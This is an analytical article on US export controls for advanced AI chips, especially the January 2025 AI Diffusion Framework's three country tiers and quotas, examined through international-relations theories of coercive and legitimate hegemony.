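# Country tiers in US AI chip export rules as a case of coercive hegemonic leadership

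## AI chips and American export licensing before 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the United States issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that sorted countries into three groups. Companies from 18 favoured allies and partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely. Roughly 120 other countries faced purchase limits and security conditions. Countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, could buy almost none. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, and formally repealed it in November 2026 through a rule that imposed licence requirements on a new list of countries.

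The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the framework. It is still disputed whether the framework was leadership that other states could accept or simply the use of market power. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing the older rules, because BIS already had most of the framework's tools by the end of 2024.

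### What the chips are for and who makes them

An advanced AI chip is a data-centre processor that does a large number of simple calculations at once. Developers need these chips both to train models on huge amounts of data and to run the finished models, which is called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. One training run takes far more computing than one chatbot answer, but chatbots give so many answers that Nvidia and Amazon have estimated inference at 80 to 90% of the computing work. A country short of chips therefore has trouble running AI services at home as well as building models.

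Governments that want to control AI tend to target chips because anyone can copy the other ingredients (data, algorithms and trained models) at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip is a physical object, so whoever has it can stop others from using it.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, had over 90% of the market in designing graphics processors for data centres, according to figures from 2021 to 2023 collected by Sastry and colleagues. These figures are only a rough guide to Nvidia's share of all AI computing today, because of their age and because they exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use. Nvidia owns no factory for its processors. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. In 2020, it had about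 90% of the contract market for the most advanced manufacturing processes, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. To print the smallest circuit patterns, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. American firms supply much of the remaining equipment and the chip-design software.

The United States does not make most of these chips, but it sits at several chokepoints, which are places in a supply network that others must pass through and that one state can close. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), lists four on which BIS built its strategy from 2022: the chips themselves, the machines that make them, the parts of those machines, and the design software. The United States and its allies together held the technological lead at each of them, so American control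 has always depended on the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others. That control may also be temporary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the period in which so few manufacturers dominate is already ending.

### How an export licence works

A BIS licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. Whether a seller needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS's list of controlled goods has a separate entry for the most powerful AI chips. The rules still apply after the goods leave America, so a company in Dubai may need a licence to resell its chips to a buyer in another country. Some sales qualify for a licence exception, which lets the seller ship without applying for a licence if the sale meets set terms.

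BIS also announces in advance how officials will review an application. They may apply a presumption of approval, which means granting the licence unless they find a reason against it, or a presumption of denial, which means refusing it unless the applicant can show why the case should be an exception. Case-by-case review has no presumption either way. A presumption of approval still restricts trade, because the buyer has to wait and disclose its plans, and officials can attach conditions or change their minds.

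To decide which destinations need what, BIS uses standing lists of countries. Five of them matter for AI chips.

| Country group | Who is in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | Close allies and partners with the widest exemptions from licensing | Japan, Germany, United Kingdom |
| A:6 | Friendly states with narrower exemptions | Israel, Singapore, Taiwan |
| D:1 | Countries that raise national security concerns | Vietnam, Kazakhstan |
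| D:4 | Countries that raise concerns about the spread of missile technology | United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| D:5 | Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran |

A country can be in more than one group. China is in all three of the D groups above, and Israel is in both D:4 and A:6. Under the AI chip rules, membership in A:5 or A:6 overrides membership in a D group, so exports to Israel did not need the licence required for the rest of D:4.

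### Reaching chips made abroad

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so American export controls would have little effect if they applied only within the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign companies make with American technology or equipment. BIS had already used a version of the rule against named Chinese companies, especially Huawei. It introduced the version for AI chips in October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022).

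Take a chip that comes off a production line in Taiwan. It needs an American licence if three things are true:

- It is powerful enough to fall under the control.
- It is the "direct product" of certain American software or technology, or it comes from a plant in which the plant itself, or a major component of it, is such a product.
- The seller knows that the chip, or a computer containing it, is going to a destination that the rule covers.

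The second condition gives the rule most of its reach, because advanced chip factories everywhere use some American machinery or software. Gibson Dunn concludes that most of the world's advanced chips still depend on American tools of this kind. When BIS extended the same mechanism to 28 Chinese companies and institutes, it explained that it did so because many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from factories outside the United States, where conventional controls would not cover them.

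The third condition is weaker, because a factory may not know what it has been asked to make or for whom. In 2023 BIS told chip factories to treat an order as a warning sign if the product had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and the customer was in a covered country or had a parent company in an embargoed one. The factory then had to establish that the product fell outside the control, or apply for a licence.

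Other states do not necessarily accept this claim of jurisdiction, and Gibson Dunn's lawyers think BIS's use of such rules has arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them abroad. But a chip maker has a strong reason to comply even if its lawyers doubt the claim, because it cannot easily replace its American tools.

### From China to third countries

The controls of 7 October 2022 targeted only China. Sellers now needed a licence to send it advanced AI chips or computers containing them, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. BIS justified the controls mainly on military grounds, saying that China was using such computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons and to speed up military decisions. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. BIS expected the chip controls to bring in about 1,600 extra licence applications a year.

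Some critics thought the United States had imposed the controls too early. Sastry and colleagues report the argument that China would have depended on suppliers in democracies for longer without the controls, which gave it a reason to build its own industry. Others answered that China had set out to do that long before 2022. Third countries were still mostly observers of the dispute, and a data-centre company in Riyadh or Hanoi could buy the same chips as one in Ohio.

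*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force from 17 November 2023, extended the licence requirement for the most powerful data-centre chips, which had covered China and Macau, to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule to match. It also tightened the measure of chip performance so that buyers could not get round the limit by combining many smaller chips.

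Among the new countries, licence applications for those in D:5 and for Macau faced a presumption of denial. Applications for D:1 and D:4 countries faced a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, in which case officials would presume denial. Sellers also needed a licence to ship anywhere in the world if they knew the buyer was such a company, for example the German branch of a Beijing cloud company.

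BIS said it was worried that chips would pass through the D:1 and D:4 countries to China. It did not accuse those countries of wanting the chips for weapons. But the lists had not been drawn up to address the risk of diversion. Group D:4 exists because of concerns about missiles, and it included all the Gulf monarchies, which soon faced delays. Malaysia was in none of the three D groups and needed no licence, though a reseller in Kuala Lumpur could pass chips on to China as easily as one in Dubai. The groups were a crude measure of diversion risk, but they had the advantage of already existing.

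Companies also objected to the 2022 controls. Many of the 43 relevant public comments BIS received on them warned that the burden on foreign resellers might lead manufacturers to redesign their products without American parts. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's similar fear that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, and that it was trying to keep the controls as focused as possible. The objection points to a limit on this kind of power, since a chokepoint works only while customers find it more burdensome to avoid than to put up with.

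### The first trusted data centres

By 2024 the licences had become a problem for American exporters as well as their customers. According to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program*, a note from another law firm, they had made it more burdensome to build data centres with American technology in many parts of the world. On 30 September 2024 BIS announced a validated end user programme for data centres as an alternative to these licences. The text appeared two days later in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official gazette.

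A validated end user is a company that the US government has checked in advance, so suppliers can ship to it without a licence for each delivery. BIS already ran such a scheme for companies in India and China. A new branch of the scheme was open to data centres in any country to which exports of the most powerful chips needed a licence, except the embargoed D:5 countries. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decided each application.

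The committee wanted to know much more than the details of a sale. Applicants had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law or a similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it, and describe any business ties with organisations on American blacklists. They also had to explain who could enter the building or log in to the machines, how they would protect their network, which suppliers they used, and how much computing their various users needed. They had to agree to on-site reviews by American officials. Once approved, an operator reported to BIS twice a year and could move its chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites. The approval letter could add conditions, such as a ban on providing computing power above a set threshold to countries of concern.

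The committee would also consider the host country's own export controls and whether its government had given the United States assurances about the safe use of the technology. BIS told interested companies that their national government would need to approach the Commerce and State departments to give these assurances.

Joining was voluntary, and a company that preferred to keep its customer list private could still apply for a licence for each shipment. Unlike in 2023, however, a foreign company could get chips faster by letting American officials inspect it, and its government could help by making promises to Washington.

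### Why officials wanted to go further

Smuggling was the most familiar worry. Officials usually called it "diversion" or "transshipment", in which a buyer in a permitted country takes delivery of the chips and then sends them on to China. A licence lets officials ask questions before the sale, but it does little to show them where the chips are a year later. Ansari argues that the 2022 and 2023 controls in general rely on someone being able to verify the end use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either.

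Chinese companies also bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. BIS cited "credible open source reporting" of this in 2023, along with reports that Chinese companies were operating data centres outside China. That year's rules covered such purchases, but only where the seller knew that the buyer's parent company was Chinese. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS was still concerned in January 2025 about subsidiaries in countries where exports did not generally require a licence.

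Chip rentals were harder to regulate. A Chinese developer can pay a data centre in another country for time on its chips, train a model there and download the result. Because no chip crosses a border, rules on shipping chips do not apply. In 2023 BIS only asked cloud companies and others to comment on possible rules, including a duty to check who their customers were. Gibson Dunn describes renting as a loophole that had for several years troubled the officials who drafted the rules.

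The remaining concern was where the largest data centres would be built. Officials worried that the clusters capable of training frontier models, the most advanced of their day, would move offshore, and wanted to keep them in a handful of countries. The other three concerns, smuggling, subsidiaries and rentals, are all ways for China to get round a control on China, and a third country could help to stop them without giving up any ambition of its own. But a limit on where frontier training takes place restricts the third country itself, however honest its companies are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended worldwide controls partly by pointing to dangers that could arise in any country. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites official assessments that advanced models could help non-experts, including non-state groups, to develop chemical or biological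 weapons, and could support powerful cyberattacks. If those assessments are right, a poorly guarded data centre is a risk wherever it is, though that does not settle who should judge which countries guard theirs well enough.

### Controls by agreement

The United States had once shared that kind of judgement with its allies. During the Cold War it controlled trade with the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work around 1950 and closed in 1994. Its members, most of NATO plus Japan and later Australia, agreed on common lists of goods, and a member that wanted to sell a listed item to the bloc generally needed the consent of the rest. The United States pressed hard for its positions and often prevailed, but it had to persuade the other governments, which could also block American sales. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement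 of 1996, is much looser. Its 42 member states agree on control lists by consensus, but each government decides its own licences and none can veto another's sale. Russia is a member, which makes consensus on anything aimed at Russia or its partners very unlikely. The United States imposed its AI chip controls outside both arrangements. BIS called the 2022 control "unilateral" and undertook to replace it with a multilateral one if an international regime adopted controls on the same technology. Wassenaar did not, and by January 2025, according to Gibson Dunn, only a handful of other countries had agreed to impose similar controls.

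## What makes a dominant state's leadership coercive or accepted

The United States needed its partners' consent in COCOM but imposed the chip controls without it. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s over how much that difference matters, usually in terms of hegemony. A hegemon is a state with enough power to set and uphold rules that other states live under. Some scholars require more than power. Ian Clark, quoted by the security website War on the Rocks, defines hegemony as special rights and responsibilities "conferred on a state with the resources to lead", which makes consent part of the definition. The first definition leaves open whether other states consented, which people dispute about the chip rules.

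### Who pays for the order

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger started the modern argument with *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the world economy needs some country to keep its market open to struggling exporters, go on lending abroad in bad times, and act as lender of last resort in a panic. The slump of 1929 went so deep and lasted so long, in his view, because Britain was no longer able to do this and the United States was able but unwilling.

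Kindleberger treated this stability as a public good, meaning that one country's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude a country from it. Every government wants it but would rather another country provided it. A very large country may provide it anyway because it gains so much from it, and smaller countries then benefit without contributing. On this view, leadership is mainly a burden for the leader.

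Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated this "benevolent" strand of the theory from a "coercive" one, in which the hegemon makes other states contribute. Robert Gilpin had described something similar in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), where the leading state resembles a government that taxes its subjects to pay for order. A coercive hegemon can also share out the benefits in its own favour. This need not leave the others worse off, since a small trading state forced to help pay for a naval patrol may still prefer the patrol to pirates. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, credit Snidal with three forms of hegemony: benign and exercised by persuasion, benign but exercised by coercion, and both coercive and exploitative. In the second form, the hegemon forces other states into an arrangement that is good for them.

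Snidal was sceptical of hegemonic stability theory, which works only if the issue at stake is a public good and states cannot organise themselves without a hegemon. He thought the first assumption greatly narrowed the theory's scope and the second was probably false, because a few mid-sized states, none able to manage alone, may have enough at stake to cooperate. His models show that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off overall and make the distribution of benefits fairer.

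AI chips are a private good, because a seller can refuse a buyer and a chip in one data centre is not available to another. The security that BIS hoped to gain is closer to a public good. If fewer badly guarded data centres mean fewer cyberattacks, every country benefits, including those that gave up nothing. One can therefore see the United States as using access to chips, which it can withhold, to get other countries to contribute to security, which it cannot withhold. But a government in Kuala Lumpur or Riyadh may not benefit from slowing China's military, and could reasonably ask whether it was contributing to that or to protection from cyberattacks.

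Gilpin thought that a dominant state maintains order from day to day largely through prestige, and not by force alone. By prestige he meant chiefly a reputation for power, which matters because states that expect to lose a contest tend to give way before it starts. He allowed that shared values could help too, a point Ikenberry and Kupchan develop in their writing on leadership that rests on "right as well as might". A state can have prestige in Gilpin's sense without any such right, because other governments may give way quickly and still resent having to.

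### Three reasons to obey

In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd (1999) distinguishes three reasons a state may follow a rule: it fears punishment (coercion), it benefits from following the rule (self-interest), or it believes the rule ought to be obeyed (legitimacy). Legitimacy in this sense is a perception, which may come from what the rule requires, how it was made, or who made it. A state can therefore see a rule as legitimate even if the rule is unjust.

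Whether a state is coerced or acts from self-interest depends on its starting point. For Hurd, coercion leaves a state worse off than before, even if giving in is then the sensible choice. A state acts from self-interest when complying is better than its other options, even if someone else has removed some of them. A single purchase can fit both descriptions. Before January 2025, a data-centre company in Malaysia could buy advanced chips without an American licence, while one in the United Arab Emirates needed a licence. If the United States asks both to accept inspections, it leaves the Malaysian company worse off but may be offering the Emirati one a better deal than before.

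Hurd expects states to behave differently depending on why they comply. A hegemon that relies on fear has to spend heavily on surveillance, and compliance drops when nobody is watching. States that comply out of self-interest keep reassessing whether they benefit, and stop complying when they get a better offer. When states accept a rule as legitimate, following it becomes a habit, and breaking it takes special thought. His main example is sovereignty, since most governments do not regularly calculate whether invading a weak neighbour would benefit them.

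Hurd also describes how Japan opposed and worked to delay the sanctions on North Korea that the United Nations Security Council was considering in 1994. Koreans living in Japan were sending between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year to North Korea, whose economy was about $20 billion, and sanctions would have had to stop that money. Yet Japan announced in advance that it would abide by whatever the Council decided. Hurd concedes that Japan may only have wanted to look like a good member and improve its chances of a permanent seat, though that motive makes sense only if other states thought the Council's decisions deserved obedience. The equivalent for chips would be a government that disliked its quota but said it would respect it because Washington was entitled to set one.

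None of Hurd's methods for detecting legitimacy is conclusive. Counting how often states comply does not show why they comply. Officials' stated reasons are biased, and so are their excuses for breaking a rule, although the fact that they feel they need an excuse is informative. An analyst can also try to show that fear and self-interest do not explain what states do, or watch whether other powerful actors help an institution in trouble. Because the framework was withdrawn early, there is little compliance to count, so the last method suits it.

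### Can coercion turn into acceptance?

Ikenberry and Kupchan think that an order that begins with threats can end up with real support. Hegemons use material rewards and punishments, but they also change what the leaders of other countries believe, a process the two call socialisation. They studied American diplomacy after both world wars and British rule in India and Egypt, and argue that material pressure usually comes first and the change of belief later.

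Ikenberry and Kupchan's other conditions for socialisation are less encouraging for the chip rules. They expect it mainly after wars and political crises, when ruling coalitions have broken up and leaders are short of legitimacy at home. Elites in particular also have to accept the dominant state's ideas. Elites in Germany and Japan did so while the United States was occupying their countries and rebuilding their institutions. No elites in the Gulf or Southeast Asia were in that position in 2025. A government there might well comply, but probably out of what the sociologist Michael Mann, whom Ikenberry and Kupchan cite, calls "pragmatic acceptance", which means complying because it sees no realistic alternative.

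David Lake, most fully in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), treats authority as a bargain in which a weaker state hands over some of its right to decide in return for security or economic stability. Neither side would agree unless it gained, and the more decisions the weaker state hands over, the more hierarchical the relationship. Lake admits that this may not describe the Soviet Union and its satellites in Eastern Europe. He thinks a continuing exchange can create a real obligation to obey, whereas Hurd would say that a state which obeys only while it benefits from the exchange is acting from self-interest. If Lake is right, the United States could earn authority over chips by giving buyers enough of what they want and keeping to the terms.

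### Power over a network

These writers mostly had in mind a hegemon with a large army and a large economy. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes a different source of power, authority over network hubs. Businesses build networks for efficiency, and the networks tend to run through a few hubs that are very hard to avoid. One is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, which by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. A state with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

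They distinguish this from having a big market and from one country's dependence on another, because the state is using the structure of the whole network. To do this, the state needs legal or physical control over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that control. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together. For example, the United States can cut others off from SWIFT, which has its headquarters in Belgium, so long as its allies agree.

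Farrell and Newman's account fits chips well, although they study finance and the internet in detail and mention supply chains only in passing. The foreign direct product rule provides the legal control, and BIS exercises it. The validated end user programme also worked somewhat like a panopticon, because data centres had to disclose so much.

A state that controls a network hub can lose that power if other states fear it enough to pay for an alternative. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables and planned to use them against its enemies, and Germany responded by developing wireless. Other states can also look for chokepoints of their own. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Farrell argues that the United States is now learning what it is like to have chokepoints used against it.

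### A worked illustration

Suppose American chips are worth 10 to a country, but to get them it must accept conditions, such as inspections and limits on resale, that reduce its benefit by 3. Its next best supplier offers chips worth 5 with no conditions.

| Situation | Value of American offer | Value of alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions cost 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 5 | Country complies |
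| Conditions cost 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 | Country leaves |
| Conditions cost 6 and the United States obstructs the other supplier | 10 − 6 = 4 | 2 | Country complies |

If the conditions impose a burden of 3, the country is better off complying, because the American chips are worth 5 more to it than the alternative. It would comply, perhaps for years, even if its government thought the conditions outrageous. Its compliance is therefore evidence about that gap in value, and becomes evidence that it accepts American leadership as legitimate only if it stays when it would be better off leaving, for example if the burden rose to 6 while the alternative was still worth 5. Even then, one would have to rule out a threat elsewhere, such as a tariff or the loss of military protection.

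In the bottom row, the United States can use a chokepoint to make the country's alternative worse, for instance through the foreign direct product rule, instead of making its own offer more attractive. The country complies again, but it now gets 4 where it used to get 7. Measuring only compliance would miss this loss.

The same arithmetic applies to the argument that everyone gains from safer AI. Suppose worldwide restrictions give the country a safety benefit worth 2 whether or not it takes part. Both figures in the top row rise by 2, to 9 and 7, so the country makes the same choice. American officials could be right that the country benefits from the controls, but that benefit would still not be why it complied.

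### The debate about predatory hegemony

A hegemon that knew these numbers could raise its conditions until they cost almost 5 and keep nearly all the gains. Walt (2026), a Harvard scholar of international relations, argues in *The Predatory Hegemon* that the United States behaves roughly this way under Donald Trump's second administration. He defines a predatory hegemon as one that treats every dealing as zero-sum and tries to get the larger share from allies and rivals alike. It prefers a deal in which it gains and its partner loses to one in which both gain but the partner gains more. A benign hegemon burdens its allies unfairly only when it must, because it expects to be safer and richer if they prosper. It also values rules that others see as legitimate and that do not change too often or without warning.

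Most of Walt's evidence concerns tariffs and military protection, and he mentions chips only once, in connection with the Emirates. He concedes that weaker states will put up with predation if they depend heavily on the hegemon's market or protection. But he expects the strategy to fail eventually, because weaker states can gradually find other partners in a world of several great powers. India's prime minister, for example, joined the leaders of China and Russia at a summit in Tianjin, China, shortly after Trump raised the tariff on Indian goods to 50%. His forecast looks weaker for advanced chips than for trade in general, because a country can find other buyers for its goods much sooner than it can find another source of the best AI processors.

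Alfredo Toro Hardy, a former Venezuelan diplomat, accepts the description of Trump's conduct in Walt's essay but doubts that "hegemony" is the right term for it. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times took up "predatory hegemony" as the theme of a series about American conduct. A rival power's use of Walt's criticism to attack the legitimacy of American leadership does not show whether the criticism is correct.

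The label does not fit the framework easily, because the Biden administration issued it. In Walt's history, earlier American governments, even when careless, directed their hostility at adversaries, not partners. The framework restricted many friendly states, but it mainly required security measures and limits on computing, not tribute. Looking at how the rule treated those states is more informative than sorting policies by president.

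Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, apply research on economic coercion to American controls over AI models. They conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. Among other things, they recommend that dependent states negotiate guarantees of access. Such guarantees would matter even to a country satisfied with its present terms, because those terms are worth less if Washington can change them next month.

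### Four tests

No single observation will show whether other states accepted American leadership in AI chips, but four questions can be put to each policy.

1. **Did the United States consult the governments concerned?** Hurd includes procedure among the sources of legitimacy. Consultation can mean a courtesy call, an invitation to comment, a negotiation or, as in COCOM, a power to refuse. Deudney and Ikenberry describe American hegemony in the West as "penetrated and reciprocal", meaning roughly that allies can get inside the American political system and influence decisions. Asking for comments after the main choices have been made is a good deal weaker than this. Urgency may justify some haste, but less easily for a rule meant to last for years.

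2. **Were the criteria public, and did officials apply them evenly?** A government can accept a low ranking more readily if it knows the reason and could do something to improve its position. If two countries present the same risk and receive different treatment, the excluded one has grounds to suspect favouritism. Officials may have secret intelligence about smuggling that they cannot publish. They can still publish the standard, and explain in confidence to a government how it falls short.

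3. **Did the hegemon bind itself?** John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the United States won support for the order after 1945 partly by accepting limits on its own power and giving weaker states a voice. A strong state has selfish reasons to do this, since others will cooperate at a lower price and the rules may outlast its strength. A treaty binds more firmly than a regulation that one department can rewrite. Promises about review dates, notice and appeals lie somewhere in between.

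4. **Could other states leave?** The option has to be real, which means another supplier or an affordable way to do without. As the illustration shows, compliance says little about consent when the alternative is poor. A good alternative does not establish legitimacy either, because a state may stay for profit. But it gives the hegemon a reason to offer decent terms.

A policy can pass some of these tests and fail others. COCOM had real consultation and formal consent, but its members relied on American protection and could not easily have left. Rules published without consultation would be predictable but still imposed.

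### Three rival readings

At least three explanations of what the United States was doing, other than seeking control over its customers, have some merit. The language of hegemony makes it easy to assume that control was the aim.

Supporters of the controls can describe them as non-proliferation, an attempt to stop a dangerous capability from spreading. Farrell and Newman list non-proliferation among the purposes for which the United States has used its network power. Ranking countries also has a respectable precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five states as nuclear powers and under which the other members agree to forgo nuclear weapons. Nearly every country has joined. But the non-nuclear members signed a negotiated text and received promises in return, including access to peaceful nuclear technology. AI chips also do mostly ordinary work, so limiting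 a country's computing restrains its banks and hospitals as well as anyone planning an attack. If the controls are a form of non-proliferation, we would expect American officials to have ranked countries by smuggling risk and quality of security, and to have had trouble explaining any ranking based on friendship.

A second possibility is a bargain of access for security, much as Lake would describe it. Buyers get the best chips with fewer delays, and the United States gets protected data centres and some assurance about who uses them. The validated end user programme already worked like this for companies that chose to apply. Such a bargain can be unequal and still worth having, but it requires that countries that do more get better terms and that Washington keeps its side afterwards. It is also harder to recognise as a bargain where the buyer previously had unconditional access, as Malaysia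 did, because the United States is then offering to return part of what it took away.

The remaining reading is that the rules were industrial policy. If the largest training clusters stayed in a handful of countries, the United States stood to gain much of the investment and cloud business that came with them. But export limits reduce American chip makers' sales, so anyone who favours this reading has to specify which American industry the policy served. It would support this reading if the United States treated an American company's data centre abroad better than an equally secure local one, or loosened the limits when a large sale was at stake and nothing about security had changed.

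Officials may have had all of these aims at once, so the best evidence comes from cases where the aims conflict. For example, an official worried about proliferation has little reason to refuse chips to a well-guarded data centre owned by a foreign competitor of Microsoft or Amazon, but one worried about American market share has a good reason to.

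## January 2025: three groups of countries and how their quotas were set

Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to countries on three American lists. Under the framework, BIS required a licence to send them anywhere, including Britain and Japan. It also widened the foreign direct product rule, so that a chip made in Taiwan with American tools came under American jurisdiction wherever it was going. BIS then restored much of this access, on terms that depended on the country.

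Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) argue in *Silent Saboteurs*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, that restricting everyone and then granting exceptions itself gave BIS leverage over data-centre companies. The companies had to accept tracking and reporting to get chips that many of them could previously buy freely.

The rule, 41 pages long in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on 13 January. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave exporters until 15 May to comply, partly so that they could study the rule and comment on it first. BIS exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as graphics cards for games, from the new licence requirement, except in sales to the third tier. The requirement also did not cover Nvidia's H20, a weaker data-centre chip, because it fell below the performance threshold.

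### The country lists

The favoured countries appear in an annex called Supplement No. 5, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries". The copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy documents, has the United States and 18 others:

- **European Union:** Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden
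- **Rest of Europe:** Norway and the United Kingdom
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan
- **North America:** Canada

Ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. Most of the 17 left out are in the east of the EU: Poland, the three Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania), Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania and Bulgaria. The other six were Portugal, Luxembourg, Austria, Greece, Malta and Cyprus. All 17 except Austria, Cyprus and Malta are also in NATO. BIS also left out Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey, which are in NATO but not the EU. In total, it excluded 19 of NATO's 32 members but included Ireland, which has never joined the alliance.

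The third tier was the existing arms-embargo list, group D:5, plus Macau. The law firm Covington counts 23 countries in this tier, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Cambodia, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe, which were not considered rivals in AI.

BIS did not list the middle tier, which consisted of all remaining countries. The usual figure of about 120 countries looks too low. The United Nations has 193 members, and subtracting the United States, the 17 favoured countries that belong to the UN (Taiwan does not) and the 23 under embargo leaves 152. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the tier grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen.

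In 2023 BIS used country lists drawn up for other purposes. In January 2025 it wrote a new list of favoured countries, which left some friendly states worse off. Israel, Singapore and Taiwan had all been in group A:6, which exempted them from the 2023 licence requirement. The new rule put Taiwan in tier one but Israel and Singapore in the middle tier.

The provisions that set up the groups and their quotas do not use the word "tier". In the codified version, eCFR's *Regional stability*, the favoured countries are "destinations listed in paragraph (a)" of the supplement, and the middle group is "all other destinations". The law firm Covington labelled the groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) avoids the word and sorts countries into authorised, restricted and "all others". The tier labels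 probably made the framework sound more hierarchical than BIS intended, but BIS itself had ranked the groups by giving them different rights, and every government could see which group it was in.

It was much less clear why these 18 countries were chosen. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS said it favoured them because their governments had measures against diversion and their economies encouraged companies to make the most of AI models. The White House described them as having strong technology protection and technology industries aligned with American security and foreign policy. Harithas infers from the list that the United States also unofficially considered how closely a country's export controls and enforcement matched its own. That could explain why loyal allies such as Poland and the Baltic states were left out.

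A government outside the list therefore had only general reasons to guide it, with no score or threshold to check itself against. Goujon and colleagues also found no procedure by which a middle-tier country could move into tier one, however much it improved its controls. The most it could obtain under the rule was a larger quota. The rule did poorly on whether its criteria were public and applied evenly, which helps to explain the protests that followed.

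### How officials would treat an application

| Destination | Ways to buy without an individual licence | Policy on licence applications |
|---|---|---|
| Tier one | General exception for buyers whose headquarters and ultimate parent are also in tier one | Presumption of approval |
| Middle tier | Small orders; purchases by validated end users | Presumption of approval up to the country allocation, policy of denial above it |
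| Third tier | None for the most powerful data-centre chips | Presumption of denial |

The White House announced that "no restrictions" applied to sales to the 18 countries in tier one, but buyers there still had to sign a one-time certificate. They promised, among other things, that without BIS's permission they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips equivalent to about 16,000 Nvidia H100s. For most companies in Germany or Japan, the requirement meant little more than signing a form.

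BIS already checked whether a buyer's ultimate parent was based in China or another embargoed country, and it now applied a similar headquarters test to all other buyers. A Polish company could not use the general exception even for a data centre in Frankfurt. A German company could not use it to move chips from Frankfurt to Warsaw, although both cities are in the EU single market.

If the Polish company applied for a licence for its Frankfurt site, it qualified for the presumption of approval because of the site's location, but it also fell under the quota policy because of its headquarters. BIS did not say in the licensing provision which would prevail.

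BIS announced that once a middle-tier country had reached its allocation, officials would review further applications under a "policy of denial". This wording is firmer than the "presumption of denial" for China, which leaves an applicant some room to argue for an exception. But a middle-tier country at its limit could still receive chips through small orders and validated end users, routes that were not open to China.

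### The country allocation

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which measures computing power and does not count chips. To find a chip's TPP, multiply the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

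989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so it doesn't depend on which kind of arithmetic the manufacturer advertises. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about the same for both.

Each middle-tier country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

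Harithas puts the price of that many chips at roughly $1.25 billion. If a government gave the United States satisfactory assurances about protecting the technology, BIS could raise the allocation by up to 100%, to about 100,000 H100s. Supplement No. 5 had a blank space for the names of countries that had given such assurances.

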